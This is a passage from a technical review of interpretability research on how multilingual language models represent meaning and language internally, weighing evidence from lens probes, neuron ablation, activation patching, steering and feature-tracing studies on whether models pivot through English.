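| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Dominance drops near the start and recovers later; a temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Low dominance until a late rise; pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

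OLMo-2 is the exception, because the mixture probe found its languages clearly separated in nearly every layer even though its training centred on English. The subject of the questions made little difference for any model. Adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when more languages share the same probability.

The team then followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through ten training checkpoints each, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. To avoid counting near-ties, they recorded a pivot only if the leading language had a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo-2, the mixture probe showed high dominance from the earliest checkpoint and few pivots. The decoded continuations settled on a leading language over the first 20% to 30% of training, and their pivot rate was moderate and rose slowly. In Apertus, both probes changed sharply between about 20% and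 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

At every checkpoint of both models, the two probes seldom chose the same leading language, and they agreed least for Apertus. Their average shares for Apertus on INCLUDE were still similar, because averages can match even when the probes disagree about individual sentences. In some cases the mixture probe gave the prompt's language less probability than it gave another non-English language.

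Bayazit and colleagues had also expected instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, to push models towards English, because its examples are often less multilingual than the original training text. They found little systematic shift, and the effects were much smaller than the changes during pretraining. That counts against the idea that these models get their English signal from instruction tuning.

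We have no direct record of which language, if any, a model uses internally, so we can't calibrate the probes against one. Bayazit and colleagues accept that their comparison of probes cannot settle "which (if any) best reflects internal computation". They therefore treat the choice of probe as part of any claim about a model's internal language.

### The directions a geometric probe discards

The mixture probe's lower English share is not necessarily more accurate. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested a measure derived from this probe on 21 models. Hidden states often vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. In every model where the measure indicated extensive sharing between languages, keeping 98% of the variance at the layer with the most sharing required only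 two dimensions, out of 1,024 or more.

The languages were still distinct in the model's hidden states. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the language of a hidden state from either the dimensions the probe retained or the ones it discarded. With the retained dimensions, it did no better than chance, about 10% for ten languages. With the discarded dimensions, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. The languages looked alike in the probe's results because the probe had removed the information about language.

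The mixture measure also made the opposite error. It showed almost no sharing in either the multilingual XGLM-4.5B or the mostly English OPT-6.7B. Yet when Holmström and colleagues trained both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55 and OPT 0.41. A different measure, which counts how many of each state's five nearest neighbours in the full space come from other languages, did separate the two models. Across all 21 models, its rank correlation with performance in other languages was 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the mixture measure. Holmström and colleagues recommend the neighbour measure but do not call it a validated measure of sharing.

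The 21 models that Holmström and colleagues tested include none of those in the table above, but Bayazit and colleagues also kept 98% of the variance. The fault may not affect all of Bayazit and colleagues' results. Their mixture probe found clearly separated languages in OLMo-2, so the dimensions they kept must have carried information about language. The low dominance in the early and middle layers of Apertus is more doubtful, because the probe would give the same reading whether the languages had really mixed or the information separating them had been discarded. Shani and Basirat's BLOOM model belongs to a family in which Holmström and colleagues found the collapse at every size above a billion parameters.

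Cosine similarity, which *LinguaMap* uses alongside the logit lens, also needs to be interpreted with caution. *LinguaMap* compares the average hidden state of an English prompt with that of its translation. In BLOOM-7.1B the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers. In Qwen-3-32B, between layers 6 and 55, it was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi. *LinguaMap* takes this as evidence of a shared space of meanings. But Holmström and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.95 between randomly chosen hidden states in BLOOM-7.1B, so 0.97 is weak evidence without a comparison with unrelated prompts. The later fall to 0.36 between English and Arabic is more informative because it is far below 0.95.

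In the logit-lens half of *LinguaMap*, English leads in Qwen-3-32B until about layer 55 but stays below 0.1 in BLOOM. If the similarities reflect shared meaning, a model can have a shared space without producing English words in its intermediate layers. However, BLOOM is weak evidence for this, because it is one of the models in which Belrose and colleagues found the lens repeating the input.

*LinguaMap*'s training experiment gives firmer evidence about the last layers. On a general-knowledge test with English instructions and questions in other languages, Qwen-3-32B answered in the question's language only 8% of the time. Training only its last two layers raised this to more than 99%. Similarity in the middle layers barely changed, but those layers were frozen and received the same prompts, so little change was possible. The result shows that a model can learn to answer in the right language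 without any change to the layers where English appears under the lens.

### Neurons that serve one language

Neuron studies test which individual parts of a model matter for processing each language. In this work, a neuron is a single row or column of one of the model's parameter matrices. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured how much a layer's output changed when a single neuron was set to zero, using a shortcut to calculate this for many neurons at once. They counted a neuron as specific to French if it was important for every document in a French sample.

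The experiment tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on summarising texts in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Switching off the language-specific neurons, about 0.13% of the total, cut Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. The method evidently finds neurons that the model needs for these languages.

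Zhao and colleagues proposed that a model first converts a question into English, then reasons in English while drawing on knowledge stored in several languages, and then answers in the original language. As evidence, they report that switching off language-specific neurons in the layers assigned to the first step lowered reading-comprehension scores by 14% in languages other than English, while English scores stayed stable. They also found fewer language-specific neurons in the middle layers' attention components, which combine information from different positions in the text.

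Both results fit the proposal, but neither shows that the middle layers use English. The damage to reading comprehension shows that other languages need some early processing that English does not, but that processing could convert them into either English or a shared form. A shared space would also produce a shortage of language-specific neurons in the middle layers. The proposal's claim about English rests on decoding the hidden states into tokens, so it has the same problems as the logit lens. In Chinese Llama, a bilingual model, Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese took over as the main language for reasoning. If that holds up, English has no special status beyond its share of the training text.

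Other neuron studies from the same year had similar results for the outer layers. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, found that neurons specific to each of six languages sit mainly in the first and last few layers, with less than 5% overlap between languages. The results for English conflict. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) reports that English has fewer neurons of its own in Llama-2 than other languages do, and suggests that a dominant language may need fewer. Zhao and colleagues found limited overlap between English and other languages in Mistral and Vicuna, and inferred that English has many neurons of its own. The studies select neurons by different methods, which may explain this disagreement too.

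### Shared neurons and "abstract thought"

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, turned to the neurons that languages have in common. They examined 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. For each language $\ell$ they found the set $\mathcal{N}^{\ell}$ of neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on every sentence in a sample, and then divided it:

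$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{\ell} \mathcal{N}^{\ell}, \qquad \mathcal{N}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} = \mathcal{N}^{\ell} \setminus \mathcal{N}_{\text{shared}}$$

A shared neuron matters for all six languages. An "exclusive" neuron for language $\ell$ is any other neuron that matters for $\ell$, so a neuron that matters for every language except Thai would count as exclusive for each of the other five. Each group makes up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons.

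Chen and colleagues divided the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive ones and compared this ratio with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Among models of the same series and similar size, the correlation averaged 0.92. But these groups are small. One consists of Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and almost any two measures that improved steadily over three generations would correlate. The looser trend across families is better evidence that sharing and multilingual skill go together, but it doesn't show which causes which.

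The claim about abstract thought depends on a second measure, which compares the damage per neuron from switching off each group:

$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |\mathcal{N}_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |\mathcal{N}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

$\Delta \text{PPL}$ is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, and the vertical bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. In older models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, both groups mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. Chen and colleagues infer that these neurons have come to support reasoning and meaning that aren't tied to any single language.

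That conclusion does not follow from a rise in perplexity, which can reflect failure at any part of predicting text, from grammar to punctuation, and not just at reasoning. Some parts of a model are also indispensable for mundane technical reasons. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that removing a single direction with unusually high variance can drastically harm performance. Neurons that feed such a direction would count as shared, and switching them off would severely harm performance in every language.

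Shared neurons would not rule out an English pivot either. If a model converted everything into English and reasoned in English, the neurons it used for that reasoning would matter for all six languages and would be classed as shared. Showing that shared neurons hold language-free concepts would require changing them and finding that the meaning of the output changes in the same way in every language.

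Chen and colleagues tested whether their categories were useful in practice by training only selected neurons on general text. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised mathematics scores in five languages by 4.0 points on average, while training random ones lowered them by 0.6. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons raised scores by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. They had predicted this pattern from the models' scores on the perplexity measure. But those scores rose with model size across the three models they trained, so size could also explain the pattern. The gains suggest that the categories are useful for choosing which neurons to train, whatever those neurons represent.

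### What a probe can establish

The strict English pivot and a shared space that leans towards English words predict much the same readings from all four kinds of probe:

| Probe | If the model converts everything into English | If languages share a space closer to English words |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | English words, then the output language | English words, then the output language |
| Tuned lens | The output language, wherever the state already records it | The output language, wherever the state already records it |
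| Gaussian mixture | Overlapping clouds, with no clear leader | Overlapping clouds, with no clear leader |
| Neuron removal | Many shared neurons in the middle layers | Many shared neurons in the middle layers |

The probes are better evidence against the hypothesis that models process each language separately. Separate processing would not easily explain why English translations appear in the middle of a French-to-Chinese task, or why nearest neighbours come from other languages. But the languages do not merge completely either. Holmström and colleagues' classifier was 96% to 99% accurate, so a French state remains recognisable as French, or at least as not English, even though it shares much of its structure with states from other languages.

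Comparing models with the same probe is also more reliable than relying on any single reading. When the correct words are known, the lens shows more English in Llama-2 than in Apertus, and a bias toward English in the method would not by itself produce that difference. The share of English in any one model is much less certain because it changes with the probe. To choose between the two columns of the table, researchers have to alter a hidden state and observe how the answer changes.

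## Experiments that alter internal states

A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. Suppose the logit lens shows "book" in the middle layers while a model translates German "Buch" into Italian. The English word might be a step towards "libro", or it might be a by-product of training on English text, which the later layers do not use. Researchers can test this by changing the state and letting the model continue. If they replace a "book" state with a "lemon" state and the answer becomes "limone", the later layers must have been using that state. The neuron studies also intervened by switching off parts of a model, but this shows only that a part matters. Swapping one meaning or language for another also shows what the part contributes.

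### Moving a state between two prompts

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it to find out when Llama-2-7B determines the language of a translation and when it determines the meaning. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word and an opening quotation mark.

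In their main example, the source prompt asks for German "Buch" in Italian, so the answer is "libro". The target prompt asks for French "citron" in Chinese, so the answer is 柠檬 (lemon). They saved the source prompt's hidden state at the final quotation mark after layer $j$, and overwrote the state at the same place in the target run:

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

$S$ and $T$ are the source and target prompts, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are their last positions. All other positions in the target run keep their own states, and the remaining layers finish the computation. Dumas and colleagues did this at each of the 32 layers, numbered from 0, for 200 pairs of prompts. The answer depended on where they inserted the state:

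| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the copied state had settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Neither language nor meaning |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The language and the meaning |

The answer "limone" is wrong for both prompts. At layer 14, the copied state already records that the answer should be in Italian, but not what it should mean. The later layers get the meaning from the word to be translated, which is still "citron" in the target run. The language therefore reaches the last position before the meaning does.

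In the last row, the logit lens would probably decode the copied state at layer 20 as English "book". Yet when the model receives that state in the middle of a French-to-Chinese task, it writes "libro". The state must also contain the information that the answer should be in Italian, even though the lens doesn't show it.

These results are still compatible with an English pivot. The model could first encode that the answer must be in Italian, then retrieve the English word "book" and translate it. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order in a study of factual recall.

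### A concept averaged over five languages

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for why language and meaning appear separately. The model's internal state for "Buch" may contain a meaning common to all languages, along with a separate record of the language. Alternatively, the meaning may be inseparable from German, so that the model needs a procedure specific to each pair of languages to translate it.

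To test this, they patched the word to be translated instead of the final quotation mark, replacing the state at "citron" with the state at "Buch" in layer $j$ and every layer above it. The model then wrote 书, Chinese for "book", with high probability as long as the patch began at layer 15 or below. Patches that began higher up came too late, because the model had already moved the meaning of "citron" to the last position.

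Next, they replaced the German state with an average over five prompts. These gave the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and asked for it in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each state is the sum of a common meaning $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

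Averaging internal states across languages preserves the meaning in full while mixing together the parts specific to each language. If meaning were inseparable from each language, the average would be an incoherent mixture that no German-to-Chinese or Spanish-to-Chinese procedure could handle.

Averaging the states from five input languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than using the single German state. Averaging over prompts with different example words but the same languages did not produce this gain. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, and averaging it with Dutch "kasteel", which means only a castle, would favour the right sense. One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may explain part of the gain. The average also helped in the other models the researchers tested,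 including Llama-2-70B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

The average didn't include English, so the result helps test whether the model pivots through English. If "Buch" stayed German until the model translated it through English at the last position, the average should have failed. But it would still have succeeded if the model had already converted each word into English at the word's own position, because all five states would then contain the same English content. The experiment is therefore evidence against a late pivot, but it can't distinguish an early pivot from a shared concept space.

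Translating single words is a narrow task, so Dumas and colleagues also had the model write definitions. They inserted an averaged state in place of another word in a definition prompt, then automatically measured how similar the model's definitions were to dictionary definitions. They were about as good as, or better than, those the model wrote when the prompt contained the word being defined. For French definitions, one set of averaged states came from prompts in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, so neither French nor English contributed to them.

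All the concepts came from a list of 200 things that are easy to draw, such as "ant" and "cloud". Dumas and colleagues leave open what happens with a word like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. English has no single word for it, so a model that depended on English words might handle it differently from "book".

### Word order before language

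Translation also has to put words in the right order. *Separating Syntax from Language* studied this with activation patching, using pairs of languages with different word orders. In one example, Llama-3-8B has to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and the prompt stops after "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because the French adjective for "green" follows the noun. The patch comes from a prompt that asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective "rode" (red) comes before the noun.

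Patches in the early layers leave the output as "voiture", French for "car". From layer 14, the model outputs "verte", French for "green". The adjective now comes first, as in Dutch, but the word is still French and the car is still green. From layer 17 the output is "groene", Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it is "rode", Dutch for "red". In this example, the model determines the word order first, then the language, and finally the meaning.

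The study tested three models on three constructions: adjectives with nouns, verbs with objects, and modal verbs. The steps occurred in the same order in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction. But the evidence for a separate word-order step is weaker than the example suggests. In Llama-3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the best patch raised the probability of a word that fit the new word order but kept the old language and meaning by only 0.05 to 0.10 on average. In mGPT, the rise was at most 0.02.

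The logit lens gives more direct evidence on whether word order passes through English. When the two larger models translate "red apple" from German into French, their middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red". German and English put the adjective first, so the noun-first order can only come from French. The study concludes that English serves as a "conceptual anchor" but not as a source of syntax. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that content words often appear in English first and function words often do not. In mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, no English appeared in the middle layers.

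Single attention heads, components that bring in information from other positions, partly determine word order. The study replaced the output of one head with its average output when the model translates into a different language. If the new language had the same word order as the old one, the prediction barely changed. If its order was different, the prediction shifted towards that order, but words from the new language did not become more likely. The shifts were small, as expected from changing one head, and less regular in Aya Expanse.

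### Steering with English vectors

Patching replaces a whole state, while steering adds something to it. A steering vector is a direction that pushes the output towards a topic, language or behaviour. Schut and colleagues define the intervention as

$$h_l(x) \leftarrow h_l(x) + \gamma v_l, \qquad v_l = h_l(\text{love}) - h_l(\text{hate})$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$ at layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets the size of the change. Subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love" removes much of what the two have in common and leaves a direction towards love. For words with no natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", Schut and colleagues instead subtracted the hidden states for a general set of sentences.

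They computed topic vectors from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used them to steer the same four models they had examined with the logit lens. A second vector pushed the output towards the desired language. In a typical trial, the model might have to continue a Dutch prompt with a sentence about animals, and they compared how well the Dutch and English vectors for "animal" produced one. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and was coherent, with no stuttering.

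English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors in the output language, so Schut and colleagues reject the idea of a language-neutral space.

There are other ways to explain the result. A topic vector is an estimate from a limited number of sentences, so it consists of the direction the researcher wants and some error:

$$v_{\text{English}} = m + \varepsilon_{\text{English}}, \qquad v_{\text{Dutch}} = m + \varepsilon_{\text{Dutch}}$$

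The English vector could steer better even if $m$, the direction for "animal", were exactly the same in both languages. A model trained on far more English probably represents English sentences more consistently, which would make $\varepsilon_{\text{English}}$ smaller and the vector more effective. English words also split into fewer tokens, so it may be easier to locate the state that contains their meaning. The English vector would also be better if the English example sentences were clearer or more typical.

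Schut and colleagues designed their sentences to be, as far as they knew, equally steerable in every language, but they acknowledge that prompts differ in how easily they can be steered. They also found that vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, and that part of the remaining difference came from the language. A shared direction with language-specific additions would produce this pattern. Averaging, as Dumas and colleagues did, would be a useful check. If a vector averaged over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin steered as well as the English one, the English advantage would look like noise.

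### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had done a similar steering experiment in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* and expected the opposite result. Their hypothesis is named after a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain links what we know from sight, sound and language. They propose that a language model likewise brings text in any language, code, arithmetic, images and sound into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The model's dominant language anchors this space, so words in that language are the easiest to decode there.

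The evidence for the hub includes comparisons of hidden states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In the middle layers, translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, even in BLOOM, where the logit lens showed no dominant language. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences avoids the problem that Holmström and colleagues found with raw cosine similarity. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese text, the lens decoded Chinese in the middle layers when the input was English.

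In their steering experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts and tried to make its continuations more positive or more negative. They steered the model with the difference between its internal states for "Good" and "Bad", or for the equivalent words in the text's own language. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance. Results for Llama-2 were very similar.

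Schut and colleagues cite this result as consistent with their own finding because English performed comparably or slightly better, but Wu and colleagues' shared hub hypothesis also predicts comparable performance. The tasks also differed, since many words can make a sentence more positive, while Schut and colleagues required one particular word. A slightly inaccurate vector would matter less in the first task, so better English vectors could explain why only the second showed a clear English advantage.

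Wu and colleagues also used English to steer output that isn't in a human language. After "4=1+", Llama would normally write "3". They added the difference between the states for "two" and "three" so that the model would write "2" and then complete the sum as "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strength, this worked in more than 90% of 846 sums. In code, a vector made from the English words "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 calls from a form like `range(10)` to `range(0, 10)`.

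After writing "4=1+2", the model would probably add "+1" however the "2" got there, because the text it has already written is part of the input for the next token. The extra "+1" is therefore weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' view that the change affects the model's reasoning. The experiment does show that a direction computed from English words can control which numeral the model writes, but they tried only English, so it can't show whether English has any advantage over French or Chinese number words.

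### The same fact in two languages

Schut and colleagues tested whether meaning and language add up as separate parts by mixing two states. Their example is the capital of Canada, in Dutch and in English. If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, then

$$\alpha\,h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

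As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the language part changes from English to Dutch while the Ottawa part stays the same. The model should therefore answer correctly at every mixture, and only the language of its answer should change. This roughly held for questions about capitals in English, Dutch, German and French. Accuracy for the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, which would be surprising if the model stored a separate, unrelated version of the fact for each language.

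Many capitals have the same name in several of these languages, which makes the test easier. For example, "Ottawa" is correct in both English and Dutch. All four languages are also related and use the Latin alphabet. A mixture of English and Chinese would be harder, since the model would have to choose between two scripts.

The models also tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but a shared space whose meanings lie closer to English words would give the same result. In the invented flower example, a state halfway between English and Chinese, with a language coordinate of 0, produced "flower".

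### One question in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that followed the pieces of "contraire" through the early layers, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to its answer. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for part of the model that uses 30 million features instead. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a word, a topic or the start of a quotation in French. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of how active features affected one another and the output. They then changed features in the original model to test whether those effects occurred there too.

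For the multilingual case, the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for the idea of an opposite combine with features for smallness to activate features for largeness. Other features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and help select the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

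Three swaps tested whether the parts were separate:

| Part changed | Source of the new features | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| From opposite to synonym | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| From "small" to "hot" | An English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| The language | Language-detecting features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

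The first two swaps used features from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. To turn an opposite into a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the new features to six times their normal activity, well outside the model's usual range. The new answer became more likely than the original at about four times normal activity in all three languages, so the features from English were no less effective on French and Chinese prompts. But the team didn't test whether features from a French or Chinese prompt would work equally well, a comparison that Schut and colleagues made with steering vectors.

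One question about opposites gives little evidence of how common shared features are, so the team took paragraphs on many subjects, with French and Chinese translations by Claude, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. To compare two versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If 100 features were active in English, 100 in French and 60 in both, the overlap would be 60 out of 140, or 43%. They used unrelated paragraphs for comparison.

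Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages. Schut and colleagues concluded the opposite about model size, that smaller models share more across languages and larger ones have more room for language-specific representations. They relied mainly on counts of words routed through English, in models that also differed in their training data. Both observations could be true if larger models share more meanings across languages but rely less on English words to express them.

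### How English is the default

In the last part of the Claude graphs, the multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model depends more on additional features specific to that word in that language. An English quotation mark instead suppresses features that would otherwise both hold back "large" in English and promote its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is its default output.

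This would explain why the logit lens shows English so often. The lens produces its readout before the features for specific French or Chinese words have had their full effect, so the strongest direct connections determine which words appear. English words could then appear even if no later layer used them as a step towards the French or Chinese answer.

Other work also finds that models shift into the output language in late layers. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that a small set of dimensions, at the same indices from the middle layers to the last, controls this shift. If so, changing those few values in a hidden state could switch the language of an answer.

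The graphs are also better evidence against a strict English pivot than any of the probes. If Claude chose the English word "large" and then translated it, the path to the Chinese answer should run through features for that English word. Lindsey and colleagues instead found a path from features active in all three languages to features for the Chinese word. However, the graphs come from a replacement model that only approximates Claude, and they gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They also leave out how Claude decides which positions to read from, which partly determines the step from "opposite" to "large", so they could miss an English route.

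### What interventions leave open

The interventions show that models can represent the meaning of a simple word separately from the language they will express it in. Researchers have changed either one while keeping the other, using several methods and models from different developers. Fully separate processing for each language can't explain this. A process in which the target language enters only at the end can't explain it either, because the state at the last position in Llama-2-7B encodes that language by layer 12.

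It is still unclear whether the models need English. When adding an English vector to a state produces the desired Dutch sentence, this shows that the English vector is sufficient, not that Dutch sentences normally depend on English. A direct test would remove English-specific information from the middle layers while a model translates from French to Chinese. If English is a necessary step, this should harm the translation more than removing German-specific information. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

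Schut and colleagues may also have reached a different conclusion from Dumas and colleagues because they tested open-ended sentences rather than single-word translations. Patching tests with whole sentences, or steering tests with single-word translations, would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the method.

A shared space also leaves some failures unexplained. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, note that a model can correctly answer a question in English that requires several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. The model may lack the facts in that language, or it may have them but be unable to retrieve them. Swapping "small" for "hot" doesn't tell us which, because the model can use both words in every language tested. Finished models also make it hard to tell how much of this depends on the amount of English in training.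 Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained their own models on different mixtures of languages before tracing their features.

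## Models trained on different mixes of languages

Harrasse and colleagues used the same design for their main models and varied only the mix of languages in the training text. If English-like states come from the amount of English in that text, they should weaken as the amount falls. If languages share the middle layers only because of English, that sharing should weaken too.

### From 90% English to none

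The main models use the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Each was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens of web text. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, depending on the model, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. The 90% mixture therefore had about 89 million tokens of Arabic. Another model was trained on equal amounts of the four other languages, without English. All the models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages.

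To trace features, the team trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of replacement network behind the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder stands in for the MLPs, the components of each layer that process every position on its own, and rebuilds their outputs from features:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

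Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $z_\ell$ lists how active each feature is. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features can stay off. $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the reconstructed output at layer $\ell'$, and the transcoder learns the matrices $W$ and lists $b$. Because of the sum, a feature from layer 3 can contribute to layer 3 and every later layer, so the transcoder doesn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. The team stopped when the features explained more than 70% of the variation in the outputs, which leaves a sizeable part of the computation unexplained.

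They then scored how multilingual each feature is. For a feature $f$, let $p_l(f)$ be the share of the text sequences activating it that are in language $l$, in a sample with equal amounts of all five languages. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Four invented features, each active in 100 sequences, show how it behaves:

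| Sequences that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 Arabic | 0 |
| 50 English, 50 French | 0.43 |
| 80 English, 5 in each other language | 0.48 |
| 20 in each language | 1 |

A mostly English feature can score higher than one that English and French share equally. The first feature would also score 0.48 if the 80 sequences were Arabic. The score therefore measures how widely languages share a feature, but not which language the feature favours.

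Harrasse and colleagues averaged the feature scores at each layer, weighting each feature by how often it was active. In all four mixtures with English, the average was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Graphs of individual prompts showed a similar arrangement for content words, but the features for prepositions were mostly specific to one language. Schut and colleagues had found the same division with the logit lens.

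### Is the shared space a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property, not an artifact of English dominance". The model trained without English supports the second part of this conclusion, because it had no English to pivot through apart from stray words in its web text.

The part about architecture is harder to accept. The 12-layer models all have the same architecture, and all learned several languages. Varying only their training data can show that the curve doesn't depend on English, but not that the architecture produces it. The curve could instead come from the training text, which describes much the same world in every language.

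The pattern did not appear in 4-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on short synthetic stories in the five languages. Every layer had a similar score. They suggest that a model needs a minimum size before the pattern emerges, but these models also learned from simpler text, so the smaller number of layers may not be the reason. Llama-3.2-1B, a finished model from Meta, showed the rise and fall, with a jump at the last layer that may come from the training of its transcoder.

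Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for models above 10 billion parameters, and they have not fully examined how much the results vary between training runs. Their no-English model was trained on equal amounts of each language. A model trained on 90% Arabic data would have shown whether another dominant language takes on the role that English has in Llama-2.

### A shared space that leans towards English

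Other results from the same models show that the amount of English still matters. For each of the other languages, Harrasse and colleagues measured what share of its language-specific features also belonged to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the model trained on 90%. The other languages overlapped more with one another in the 20% model, at 89% on average, but this gap had almost closed in the 90% model. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a point on which the other languages converge.

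These percentages conflict with the paper's definition. A feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to both Arabic and English only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The calculation must have used a looser rule, and the trend is only tentative evidence.

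The graphs of single prompts are more persuasive. To complete "The opposite of 'men' is", the models need a group of features that links men and women. In the 90% English model, this group was missing from the graphs for languages in which the model answered incorrectly, including Arabic. It appeared in Arabic from the 50% mixture onwards. The graphs for incorrect answers also contained features that copied "men". When the researchers strengthened the men-and-women features and weakened the copying ones, the model answered correctly, though they had to search over a wide range of strengths. So the 90% model had a shared space by the entropy measure, but the Arabic prompt did not activate the part needed for the correct answer.

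Even when English made up 20% of the training data, English prompts activated the relevant features most strongly, which Harrasse and colleagues attribute partly to how the tokenizer splits Arabic words. Dominant languages also had fewer features that were active across most of their text. That fits the finding that English is Claude's default output language, since a model needs fewer features to select its default language.

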